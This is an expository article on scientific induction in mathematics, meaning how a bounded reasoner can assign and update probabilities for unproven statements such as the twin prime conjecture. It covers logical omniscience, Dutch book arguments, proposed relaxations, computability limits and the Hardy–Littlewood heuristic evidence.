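# Scientific induction in mathematics: how a bounded agent should assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements

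## What does a probability for an unproven mathematical statement mean?

Scientific induction in mathematics is the practice of giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, and revising them as evidence comes in, much as a scientist does with a hypothesis about nature. The usual example is the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by exactly two, such as 11 and 13. The journalist 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, traces it to 1849, when the French mathematician de Polignac proposed that every even number occurs infinitely often as the gap between neighbouring primes. The conjecture is still open, but many number theorists would call it very probably true. This is slightly odd, because the conjecture is already either true or false, and no future event could change which.

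The subject's name comes from a December 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI safety theory. "Scientific induction in mathematics" was one of the workshop's two main themes. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the short reports that came out of it, including one on this theme by the mathematician Jeremy Hahn, *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (2013). Hahn wrote up work done with Paul Christiano and others during the workshop or just after it. Their goal was to find the best prior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner should give mathematical statements before updating on evidence, or at least some properties that a good prior should have. They also found that the best prior then available gives the wrong probabilities to individual cases when the overall frequency is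 known.

### Uncertainty without chance

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Nobody has the computing power to find it, and most people will give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. Yet the digit is fixed, and nothing about it is random. Nobody has even proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π in the long run.

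A person looking at a face-down playing card has to turn it over to learn which card it is, because she lacks an observation that thinking can't supply. For the digit of π, she lacks only computation, since she already knows the definition of π and that definition fixes the digit.

The same goes for "there are at least X twin prime pairs below Y", with specific values for X and Y. There are eight pairs below 100, which anyone can check by hand in a minute or two. If Y is 10^100 and X is a plausible guess, the method of counting is the same, but no computer will ever finish. An agent's credence in that sentence (its degree of belief, between 0 and 1) reflects how far the agent's computation has got.

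Credences of this kind can be quite precise. Yuan notes that, before any divisibility tests, a reasonable credence that some large and complicated number N is prime is about 1/ln N, roughly the frequency of primes among numbers of that size. For N near 10^100, this is about 1/230. Checking the last digit shows that N is odd, which doubles the credence to about 1/115. Adding up the digits shows that 3 does not divide N, which raises it to about 1/77. A full primality test would move the credence to 0 or 1, even though N itself stays the same throughout.

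### Sentences, proofs and evidence

A *sentence* is a statement in a fixed formal language, such as that of arithmetic. *Peano arithmetic* is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. They govern zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of mathematical induction. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A computer can therefore check any proof, however hard it was to find. A sentence is *independent* of the axioms if they neither prove nor refute it. The standard example is a sentence expressing that Peano arithmetic never leads to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's 1931 work showed that the axioms cannot prove this sentence.

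Hahn imagines a mathematician with a finite memory, who holds only some of the sentences of the language in mind and gives each of them a credence. If this mathematician is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, they will also be certain of the axioms' simple consequences. They can remain uncertain about a sentence because its proof runs through sentences that do not fit in memory, or because the sentence is independent of the axioms and so has no proof. A larger memory helps only in the first case. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is independent.

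Credences change by *conditioning*. On learning some evidence E, the agent replaces its credence in a hypothesis H by P(H|E), its credence in H given E, which Bayes' rule supplies:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) · P(H) / P(E)

The rule, familiar from medical tests, also works in mathematics. In the discussion below Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield gives an example developed from the mathematician George Pólya's writings on plausible reasoning. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, in terms of the height h and the radii r and R of the two circles. She is unsure of her algebra and gives the formula a 50 per cent chance of being correct. A friend points out that when h is zero, the shape becomes a flat ring and her formula gives the ring's correct area. A correct formula must pass this test. Suppose her credence that the formula is wrong but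 still passes was 0.1. Then P(E), her prior probability that the formula passes, is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and her credence in the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the 0.1, the probability she gave to a wrong formula passing the test. Had she thought that wrong formulas always pass, the test would have left her at 50 per cent, and with 0.01 in place of 0.1 she would have ended at 99 per cent. She could also have worked out the result of the test from what she already knew. She knew the area of a flat ring, and substituting h = 0 into her formula gives its value there, so an agent who had worked out every consequence of its beliefs would have learned nothing from the friend. Standard probability theory assumes such an agent, an assumption called *logical omniscience*.

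### Two kinds of conjecture

What counts as evidence for a conjecture, and what would settle it, depends a good deal on its logical form. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For any one even number a computer can finish the check, since there are only finitely many pairs to try: 28, for instance, is 5 + 23. Logicians call a sentence of this form Π1 (read "pi-one"). It is a claim that every number passes a test a computer can finish:

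for every n, T(n)

A single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence, but no finite number of successful checks proves it. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π1 sentence, so if it were false, the calculation verifying a counterexample would be a disproof in Peano arithmetic. A proof that the conjecture is independent of Peano arithmetic would therefore also prove that it is true.

The twin prime conjecture has a further step in it. To claim that there are infinitely many pairs is to claim that, however far out one starts, another pair lies further on:

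for every n, there is a p greater than n such that p and p + 2 are both prime

This is a Π2 sentence, of the form "for every n there is an m such that T(n, m)". Checking finitely many cases can neither prove nor refute it. A newly discovered pair shows only that the pairs had not run out by that point. A long stretch without pairs doesn't show that they have run out, because the next pair may lie just beyond it. The argument from independence to truth also fails here.

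A sentence's logical form doesn't show how hard it is to prove. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, an essay on prediction markets for such sentences, also lists "there are infinitely many primes" as Π2, and Euclid proved it. Sentences on the same subject can also have different forms. "For every n above 10 there is a twin prime pair between n and 10n" is Π1, because the search for a pair is finite for each n. This is a stronger claim than the twin prime conjecture, so proving it would prove the conjecture, but a counterexample to it would not refute the conjecture.

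### A credence as a price

The usual account of credence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats it as a price. An agent with credence 0.9 in a sentence will pay anything under 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and will sell the ticket for anything over 90 cents.

This works without trouble for sentences that a finite computation decides. Two people can bet on the number of twin primes below some bound and settle the bet once they have enough computing power to do the count. One example is a tiny play-money market, *Does there exist more than 51 Mersenne primes below 2^136279841-1?* (Mersenne primes are primes that are one less than a power of two.) GIMPS, the volunteer project that searches for them, still has to confirm some of its test results on a second computer, and it aims to finish by 2030. The market's price implies a 10 per cent chance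 that the recheck will find a missed prime. With so few traders and no real money, the figure is unreliable as an estimate, but its meaning is clear.

A bet on a whole conjecture can't be settled until someone proves or refutes it, which can take a long time. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about the distribution of the primes in 1859. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true when, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs over it the next day and that every step passed. It also reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which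 include Riemann's, by the end of the year. Their low figure is compatible with the mathematicians' confidence, because "the hypothesis is true" and "someone will prove it this year" are different statements, and a person can sensibly give the first a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01.

A third sentence, "this proof is correct", needs its own credence. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his at 98 or 99 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. The software confirms that the steps follow, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so a small doubt remains even when a bet looks settled.

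A forecast of when a conjecture will be resolved is easily confused with the probability that it is true. *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, collected predictions from 29 forecasters, and their latest estimate was August 2042. Someone who is sure the conjecture is true and someone who is sure it is false could both agree with that estimate.

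A more serious problem is that a ticket on a Π2 sentence can pay only when somebody finds a proof. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* makes this point about the infinity of primes, which no amount of counting can verify or falsify. A market can pay out on it only because Peano arithmetic proves it. The price therefore depends on beliefs about proofs as well as beliefs about truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has credence 0.9 in the twin prime conjecture, and expects a proof within the life of the ticket with probability 0.5 if it is true, and a refutation with probability 0.1 if it is false. A ticket that pays only on a proof is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 cents, to this agent, rather than the 90 cents that would match its credence. If the ticket also refunds its price when the question is still open at the end, it is worth 0.45/(0.45 + 0.01), or about 98 cents.

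A credence in Goldbach's conjecture could be defined through bets that can be settled, namely bets on "no counterexample up to N". It would be the value that the prices of these bets fall towards as N grows. But finding that value takes infinitely many bets, as the same essay observes, and for the twin prime conjecture it takes a limit of limits.

### A credence as a choice between futures

Benja Fallenstein, who summarised the workshop's results for a wider readership, suggested a way to avoid needing a proof. In this thought experiment, a completely trustworthy being tells someone that she lives in a computer simulation and offers her a choice. It can toss a coin that lands heads with probability p, then run the simulation forever on heads or shut it down on tails. Or it can rewrite the simulation to search for twin primes and run for one more step each time it finds a pair, so that the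 simulation never ends if there are infinitely many pairs. If she finds the two offers equally good, p is her credence in the twin prime conjecture.

Fallenstein immediately added that this is not quite right. Even if the conjecture is false, the second offer may keep her world going for a very long time before the pairs run out, whereas tails ends it immediately. Suppose running forever is worth 1, an immediate shutdown is worth 0, and the long but finite run is worth v. If her credence in the conjecture is q, the second offer is worth q + (1 − q)v and the coin is worth p. At q = 0.9 and v = 0.1, she is indifferent when p is 0.91, which is one percentage point above her credence. The two numbers are equal only if she cares solely about whether the run is endless.

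Despite this flaw, the example's payoff, unlike the ticket's, depends on whether the conjecture is true and not on whether a proof exists. This requires assuming that there is a fact of the matter about whether the search goes on finding pairs forever. One participant in the discussion of Fallenstein's summary did not accept this, and suspected that the talk of probability was really about imagined worlds in which someone eventually proves the conjecture. But the assumption seems modest, since anyone who thinks that a given program either keeps producing output or at some point stops has already made it.

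### Whether the number matters

The same participant had a more practical objection. He asked in what situation it would matter which of two methods was right if one gave the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0.99 and the other gave it 0.9999. He accepted "there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a proof in 2014", since a forecaster can make many such predictions and check how often they come true. He saw no similar way to test a probability for a statement about numbers whose truth never changes, and no decision that might depend on it.

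The complaint fails for finite sentences. Suppose a company is about to rely on a particular large number being prime and will lose $1 million if it is not. A conclusive test costs $1,000. If the company's credence that the number is prime is 0.99, the expected loss from skipping the test is $10,000, so it should run the test. At 0.9999, the expected loss is $100, so it should skip the test. The replies in the discussion extended this argument to agents whose surroundings contain large computations. One example was an agent next to a supercomputer that dispenses something valuable whenever it finds a twin prime. Another was an agent that has to deal with other programs, where the outcome of its action depends on what their code will compute. To act well, such agents need credences about computations they have not run.

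The complaint still has some force against the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. If two agents agreed on every finite question about twin primes and disagreed only about this claim, it is hard to think of an ordinary decision they would make differently. It would take something like Fallenstein's simulation for their choices to differ. In practice, though, credences about the infinite claim and the finite ones are connected. Someone who comes to doubt that there are infinitely many twin primes should also become slightly less confident of finding a pair between 10^50 and 10^51, and a supercomputer can search for such a pair.

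## Why does standard probability theory forbid uncertainty about mathematics?

The friend's remark about the cone raised someone's credence only because she had not yet worked out what her own formula implied. Standard probability theory has no room for a person in that position, and the reason takes two lines. Suppose that A implies B. Then "A and not B" is a contradiction, which has probability 0, so

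P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) = P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

If A implies B, standard probability theory requires anyone to be at least as confident of B as of A. So if B is a theorem of arithmetic and A is the set of axioms its proof uses, an agent who is certain of A must be certain of B, whether or not anyone has found the proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the claim as of "1 + 1 = 2".

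In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne put 2^67 − 1, a number of 21 digits, on a list of primes. He was wrong. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that the number is composite, by a method that yields no factors, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole published the factors:

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Written out line by line, this multiplication is a proof in Peano arithmetic that 2^67 − 1 is composite. The axioms implied this in 1644 just as they did in 1903, so if Mersenne was certain of the axioms, standard probability theory required his credence in "2^67 − 1 is prime" to be 0.

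A more careful reasoner would still have violated standard probability theory. About 1 in 46 numbers the size of 2^67 − 1 are prime. Any prime factor of 2^67 − 1 must leave remainder 1 when divided by 134, so no prime below 269 can divide it, which raises the estimated chance that it is prime to about 1 in 5. That seems a sensible credence for someone who can't take the calculation further. But philosophers call credences *coherent* only if they obey the laws of probability and respect every logical relation between sentences, and by that standard 0.2 is a mistake of the same kind as 0.99.

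A coherent agent can still be uncertain about some of mathematics. Yuan describes coherent credences that give Peano arithmetic probability 1 as a probability distribution over its *models*, the structures in which all its axioms hold. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it is true in a model drawn at random from this distribution. Theorems are true in every model, so only independent sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor disprove, can have credences strictly between 0 and 1. A coherent agent may give the twin prime conjecture 0.9 only if the conjecture is independent of the axioms. Number theorists who call it "very probably true" are not claiming that it is independent.

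The same assumption causes trouble in physics. In 1915, Einstein showed that his new field equations accounted for a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over half a century and that Newton's theory does not explain. This made him more confident of the equations. Yet he was already certain of the evidence e, and when P(e) = 1, Bayes' rule gives P(h|e) = P(h), so e cannot raise his credence in the hypothesis h. The philosopher Daniel Garber took up this puzzle, which came from Clark Glymour, in his 1983 paper *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. He argued that Einstein became more confident because he learned that h entails e, which a logically omniscient Einstein would have known from the start. Garber also thought it absurd to hold people to such different standards for logical and empirical facts. He wrote that not knowing the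 first prime after a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### No program can comply

However much computers improve, no program can reach the ideal of coherence for arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable assignment of credences both gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and adds up correctly over mutually exclusive sentences.

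A short proof of this result assumes that such a program exists and can compute any credence to within 1/4. We could then answer "yes" for a sentence if the program's estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Provable sentences would all get a "yes" because they have credence 1, and refutable sentences would all get a "no" because they have credence 0. Independent sentences could get either answer. This procedure would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones and always give an answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) cites the logician Raymond Smullyan's 1958 work for the fact that no program can do this.

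To see why, suppose someone has written the sorter. Build a program D that has access to its own code, which is a standard programming trick. D runs the sorter on the sentence "D outputs 0" and then does the opposite:

- If the sorter answers "yes", D outputs 1. Peano arithmetic can verify this finite calculation, so it refutes the sentence, and the sorter should have answered "no".
- If the sorter answers "no", D outputs 0. Peano arithmetic proves the sentence, and the sorter should have answered "yes".

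The sorter is wrong either way, so neither it nor the program for the credences can exist. The argument applies only to theories strong enough to describe computations. A program can decide every sentence about the whole numbers with addition alone, so the argument doesn't apply there, but that language can't even define a prime.

A program that supplies ever-better lower bounds on each credence doesn't help either. A lower bound on the credence in "not φ" gives an upper bound on the credence in φ, so the two bounds together would determine the credence, and Mercier and colleagues rule this case out too. They do find coherent credences that are *computable in the limit*: a program's successive guesses approach each value, but the program never indicates that it has reached it. They think this is of little use to a finite reasoner, who never knows how far the current guess is from the final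 value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) adds that a program can assign any credence to a theorem until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still count as coherent in the limit. Such a program gives no guidance before the proof is found, which is when the agent needs a credence.

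Whether 2^67 − 1 is prime is computable by trial division, and Mersenne lacked only the time to do it. An agent can also lack memory. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent reasoning about a world it is part of is smaller than that world, so it can't store even one complete hypothesis about it, let alone deduce what the hypothesis implies.

### Whether an unreachable standard still binds

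Some philosophers accept all this and still keep the standard. Lopez-Wild describes a recent exchange about this in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideal reasoners because she sees no principled reason for theories of limited reasoners to draw the lines they do, such as excusing poor memory but not wishful thinking. David Thorstad replies that the line falls at an agent's cognitive architecture, the capacities that stay fixed over time. On his view, what is rational for a person depends on her abilities.

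Lopez-Wild wants a standard that is the same for everyone but that somebody could meet. He proposes that a norm applies to real agents only if a computer program with unlimited time and memory could satisfy it. Given the theorem above, this proposal implies that nobody is irrational merely for failing to be coherent over the whole of arithmetic.

Lopez-Wild's principle excuses less than it seems to. It doesn't protect the careful reasoner with a credence of 0.2, because a program can factor 2^67 − 1. Thorstad's principle does protect this reasoner, but its standard varies from one person to the next. That variation looks hard to avoid for mathematical uncertainty, because a longer calculation would settle most of the questions that people are unsure about.

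### A bookmaker who computes more

The classic argument for coherence is that an agent with incoherent credences can be sold a set of bets, each acceptable at her own prices, that together lose money however things turn out. Such a set is called a *Dutch book*. Suppose someone has credence 0.2 that 2^67 − 1 is prime and 0.7 that it is composite. A bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on each claim from her, for 90 cents in total. She must pay $1 on one of the tickets, so she loses 10 cents. The bookmaker doesn't need to know which ticket will win. She could have spotted the problem herself by adding up her prices.

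If she corrects the second credence to 0.8, that bookmaker can no longer exploit her, but Cole can. He sells her the "prime" ticket for 20 cents, knowing that it is worthless. The number is composite in every possible state of the world, so she was certain to lose, and this single bet is formally a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks. She would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every such bookmaker.

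This doesn't seem to count against her. A bookmaker who has peeked at a face-down card can also take her money, and nobody concludes that her credences about the card were irrational. Defenders of coherence will rightly say that the cases differ, because the card could have been another card and the number could not have been prime. But she can't use that difference, since she can't tell from what she knows which way to move her price, and finding out may cost more than the bet is worth. The statistician Leonard Savage made this point in 1967 about a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, a person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. A better precaution is to ask why someone with a faster computer is so keen to sell, and to treat the offer as evidence.

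The argument does support something weaker. An agent should not be open to a sure loss that she could have seen coming from logical relations she already recognises. (Logical induction, a later theory, restricts the bookmakers instead, to those whose strategies a computer can run quickly.)

### Three ways to loosen the requirement

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) weakens the standard requirement so that an implication constrains an agent's credences only once the agent has recognised it. Before anyone had shown that 2^67 − 1 is composite, an agent was allowed a credence of 0.2 that it was prime. After checking Cole's multiplication, the agent must lower that credence to 0. The ordinary laws of probability still apply to the logical relations the agent knows about, but the credences are no longer guaranteed to be coherent as a whole, since they may conflict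 in ways that nobody has noticed.

Garber instead lets the agent be uncertain about the implication itself. He rejected the idea that an agent should simply aim at coherence and repair its credences after each discovery, partly because this gives so little guidance on how to repair them. He treats "A entails B" as a further sentence with its own credence, and the agent conditions on it in the usual way. To connect this sentence to its meaning, he requires the credence in B to be 1 given A and "A entails B". Suppose, with invented numbers, that Einstein gave his equations a credence of 0.3, and gave a credence of 0.5 to their entailing Mercury's motion if they were true and 0.1 if they were false. When he finds the derivation, his credence in the equations rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.07), or about 68 per cent.

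Under Garber's constraint, an agent who is certain of the axioms must give the twin prime conjecture at least as much credence as it gives to "the axioms entail the conjecture". The same holds for the conjecture's negation. If the agent gives 0.6 to a proof existing and 0.05 to a refutation existing, its credence in the conjecture must lie between 0.6 and 0.95.

Garber's approach keeps all of probability theory, including Bayes' rule. But the agent must still recognise every truth that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone, and checking these by truth table takes 2^n rows for n basic sentences. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, finds serious internal difficulties in Garber's answer to the puzzle about Mercury and in its successors, and argues that classical Bayesian theory can solve the puzzle on its own. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the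 problem of old evidence* argues that two 2015 versions of Garber's answer, which cover hypotheses that explain the evidence without entailing it, are unsound or poorly motivated. Even if Howson is right about Mercury, a classical solution still assumes logical omniscience, so it cannot represent a person's uncertainty about 2^67 − 1.

Haim Gaifman, in 2004, and Hahn, in the note from the MIRI workshop, instead limit the sentences that the rules cover. If S is the finite set of sentences that Hahn's mathematician has in memory, two sentences in S must have equal credences when S contains every line of a proof that they are logically equivalent. P(φ) must also equal P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) if all three sentences are in S. If S contains the lines of Cole's multiplication, "2^67 − 1 is prime" must have credence 0. If S contains neither those lines nor any other refutation, a credence of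 0.2 is allowed.

A program can check whether credences meet these conditions, because only finitely many sentences are involved. But the agent's credences must immediately respect any proof inside S, however hard it is to find. A set of a few million sentences could contain a proof that the agent would need years to find, so the agent is still omniscient within S. Its credences also depend on which sentences are in S. Adding the lines of a calculation to S can move a credence from 0.2 to 0, even if the agent has not looked for a connection between them.

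### Whether probability is the right tool

Some people, including Wei Dai as well as Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (*What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, 2012), doubt that these repairs are worth making. The difficulty is that standard theory assigns probabilities to events, which are sets of possible states of the world. Neither "2^67 − 1 is prime" nor "0 = 1" is true in any possible state, so both describe the same empty event. Someone who gives the first a credence of 0.2 and the second 0 has assigned two probabilities to the same event, so the usual reasons for using probabilities do not apply to her numbers.

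One reply is to change what counts as a state. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) let a "world" be any assignment of true and false to sentences, including inconsistent ones, because a limited reasoner can't always tell which are consistent. The agent then spreads its credence over the worlds it has not yet ruled out. The two sentences now describe different events, and the Dutch book argument works again over those worlds. Mercier and colleagues also suggest looking in this direction, but they warn that if the agent respects no inferences at all, there is little point in attaching its credences to sentences of logic. They suggest that, at a minimum, an agent who has learned both A and that A implies B should be certain of B.

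Another option is to keep the classical standard and measure how far an agent falls short of it. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had earlier developed such measures, based on the size of the sure loss relative to the stakes. On a $1 ticket that 2^67 − 1 is prime, an agent with a credence of 0.2 loses 20 cents and one with a credence of 0.99 loses 99 cents, so under this measure the careful reasoner does better than the confident one. But nobody can work out these losses without knowing whether the number is prime, so the measure can't help someone choose a credence.

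There is also a practical reason to keep using probabilities. The company deciding whether to pay for a primality test needs some numerical estimate to base its decision on. The doubters are right that the standard arguments, as they stand, don't justify that estimate. But the company still has to decide, and probabilities over the worlds it has not ruled out at least let it do so consistently.

The looser rules don't specify which probability to choose. In 1995 Olivier Ramaré proved that every even number is the sum of at most six primes. Garrabrant and colleagues report that this tempted them to raise their credence in Goldbach's conjecture that two primes are enough, and they ask by how much. Hacking's rule allows any answer, because nobody knows of an implication from Ramaré's theorem to the conjecture. Garber's agent can condition on the theorem, but its new credence in the conjecture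 depends entirely on the credences it started with.

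## What evidence is there for the twin prime conjecture short of a proof?

An agent that conditions on new theorems needs initial credences. For the twin prime conjecture, number theorists get theirs by modeling the primes as a random set that thins out at the same rate. Anyone can compare the model's predictions with actual counts.

### The random model

Near a large number n, the frequency of primes is about 1/ln n. In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér used this fact to build a random model of the primes, in which each whole number n independently has a probability of about 1/ln n of being labelled "prime". Because the labels are independent, n and n + 2 are both "prime" with a probability of about 1/(ln n)². Near 10^50, where ln n is about 115, this is about 1 in 13,000.

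The expected number of pairs below a given limit is the sum of these probabilities for every n below that limit. Since (ln n)² is always smaller than n, each term is larger than 1/n. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without bound, so the expected number of pairs does too. Because the tosses are independent, it follows that the model produces infinitely many pairs with probability 1.

But the same argument also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes n and n + 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The model gets this wrong because it doesn't account for divisibility. An agent shouldn't put much weight on the model's prediction about twin primes until someone has fixed that flaw.

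G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had already published a prediction with the right repair in 1923. For each prime p, compare the chance that p divides neither n nor n + 2 with the chance that p divides neither of two unrelated numbers. The ratio of the two chances is the correction for p:

- For p = 2, two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is, so n and n + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2. The correction is 2.
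- For p = 3, two unrelated numbers both escape division with probability 4/9. For n and n + 2 to escape, n must leave remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. The correction is 3/4.
- For any larger p, the same calculation gives (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)². This is 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7, and it approaches 1 as p grows.

Multiplying all the corrections together gives about 1.3203. The predicted number of twin prime pairs below x is then

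1.3203 × ∫ dt/(ln t)², with t running from 2 to x

Since n and n + 1 are never both odd, the correction at p = 2 is 0, which removes the false prediction of infinitely many prime pairs of this form. For twin primes, the corrections multiply the expected count by a positive constant, so that count still grows without bound.

### Predictions and counts

Here are the predictions with and without the correction, alongside the actual counts. The last count is the work of Tomás Oliveira e Silva.

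| Pairs below | Uncorrected model | Hardy–Littlewood | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 10^8 | 333,530 | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| 10^18 | 612,483,092,843,093 | 808,675,901,493,606 | 808,675,888,577,436 |

Hardy and Littlewood's prediction for the number of twin prime pairs is about 1 per cent too high for pairs below a million and about one part in 60 million too high for pairs below 10^18. If coin tosses determined the pairs, the count would typically differ from its expected value by roughly the square root of that value, which is about 91 at a million and 28 million at 10^18. The actual differences are 79 and 13 million.

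Hardy and Littlewood derived the number 1.3203 from divisibility alone, without fitting it to the counts, and the same derivation gives predictions for other gaps. If 3 does not divide n, it does not divide n + 6 either, so for pairs of primes six apart the correction at p = 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4. There should therefore be twice as many of these pairs as twin primes, and there are 16,386 below a million. Primes four apart have the same corrections as twin primes, and there are 8,144 such pairs below a million.

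We can estimate how much such a match should move a credence by comparing Hardy and Littlewood's formula with a vaguer rival, under which the number of twin prime pairs up to 10^18 is equally likely to fall anywhere within 1 per cent of their figure. If the formula's errors are about as large as the random variation in coin tossing, the actual count is about 200,000 times as probable under the formula as under the rival. An agent that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the formula would end with odds of about 200 to 1 in its favour.

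This is strong evidence about the pairs below 10^18. But we would expect exactly the same counts if the formula worked up to 10^18 and the pairs ran out at some later point, so the counts can't be evidence against that hypothesis. Only the agent's starting credences can make it unlikely. The model rules out such an ending, since the formula predicts over 6 × 10^15 more pairs between 10^18 and 10^19, so an agent that doubts the twin prime conjecture is doubting that the model will keep working.

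### A new largest pair

Participants in the MIRI workshop suggested that each discovery of a new largest pair of twin primes should slightly raise an agent's credence in the conjecture. Lamb's *Two numbers set a record — and not just for being book length* describes one such discovery. In September 2016 PrimeGrid, a large online volunteer project, found a pair with 388,342 digits each. The previous record pair, from 2011, had 200,700 digits each.

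The discovery excludes only the possibility that the pairs ran out between the old record and the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has credence 0.99 in the conjecture and thinks that, if it is false, there is a 5 per cent chance that the pairs ran out in that stretch. PrimeGrid's search is then 95 per cent as likely to succeed if the conjecture is false as it is if the conjecture is true. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, which raises the agent's credence from 0.99 to about 0.9905.

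So the workshop's remark is correct, but the increase is tiny, because the agent already expected a pair based on the model. A failure would have been much more informative. If PrimeGrid had searched far enough to expect ten pairs under the model and had found none, the probability of that result under the model would have been e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. A long run of such failures would be good reason to abandon the model, even though it could never refute the conjecture.

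The close match between the counts and the formula was more informative than the record, because the formula could easily have been off by a thousandth of a per cent at 10^18, which would have been an error of 8 billion pairs.

### Where the model has misled

In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that Cramér's coin-flip model is wrong about short intervals. For an interval that starts at x and has length (ln x)³, the model predicts about (ln x)² primes, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as x grows. Maier showed that, however large x gets, some of these intervals contain at least a fixed percentage more primes than predicted, and others at least a fixed percentage fewer. Small divisors are again responsible, because in some places unusually many numbers are divisible by none of the small primes.

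In 2016, Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan found another surprise in the last digits of consecutive primes. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each ending is about equally common. But among the first hundred million primes, a prime ending in 1 is followed by another ending in 1 only about 18 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected if consecutive endings were independent. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan could account for this bias using Hardy and Littlewood's predictions for pairs, so if anything it is evidence for the corrected model.

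Both of these failures are errors of some percentage. If the twin prime conjecture is false, the corrected model makes a much larger error, because it predicts infinitely many pairs beyond a point where there are none. I would not expect that from a model that gets the count right to about eight digits.

Still, Maier's theorem is a good reason not to be too close to certainty. Experts had trusted the random model on short intervals, and it took a proof to show that they were wrong. Researchers have no agreed rule for deciding when a heuristic argument includes enough corrections, although some have tried to write one.

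### Bounded gaps

Mathematicians have also proved weaker results. Let H be the smallest gap between neighbouring primes that occurs infinitely often. The twin prime conjecture is that H = 2. In 2005 Daniel Goldston and two colleagues showed that H is at most 16, but, as Scientific American reported, they had to assume another conjecture that nobody knows how to prove. It concerns how evenly the primes are spread among the possible remainders when they are divided by large numbers. Nobody could show without such an assumption that H was finite until 2013, when Yitang Zhang proved that it is at most 70 million.

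The twin prime conjecture implies Zhang's theorem, so learning the theorem can only raise a coherent agent's credence in the conjecture. The size of the increase depends on how likely the agent thought the theorem was if the conjecture were false. Suppose the agent began with a credence of 0.95 and thought that, if there are only finitely many twin primes, there was an even chance that every other fixed gap between primes also occurs only finitely often. Zhang's theorem rules out that possibility, so the agent's credence rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.025), or about 0.97.

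Later proofs start from a pattern of offsets, such as 0, 2, 6, 8, 12, chosen so that no prime always divides at least one entry. They slide the pattern along the number line and give more weight to positions where the entries have few small divisors. If the weighted average number of primes in the pattern is above one, some position contains at least two primes, and the gap between them is no longer than the pattern. James Maynard used an improved form of this method to lower the bound on the gap to 600. In 2014 the online collaboration Polymath lowered it to 246, the length of the shortest suitable pattern with 50 entries.

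Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, gives figures that show how far this is from the twin primes. In the basic version of the method, a pattern must score above 4. A pattern with 54 entries just passes, with a score of about 4.01, but one with two entries scores only 1.39. (Polymath needed a further refinement to get from 54 entries to 50.)

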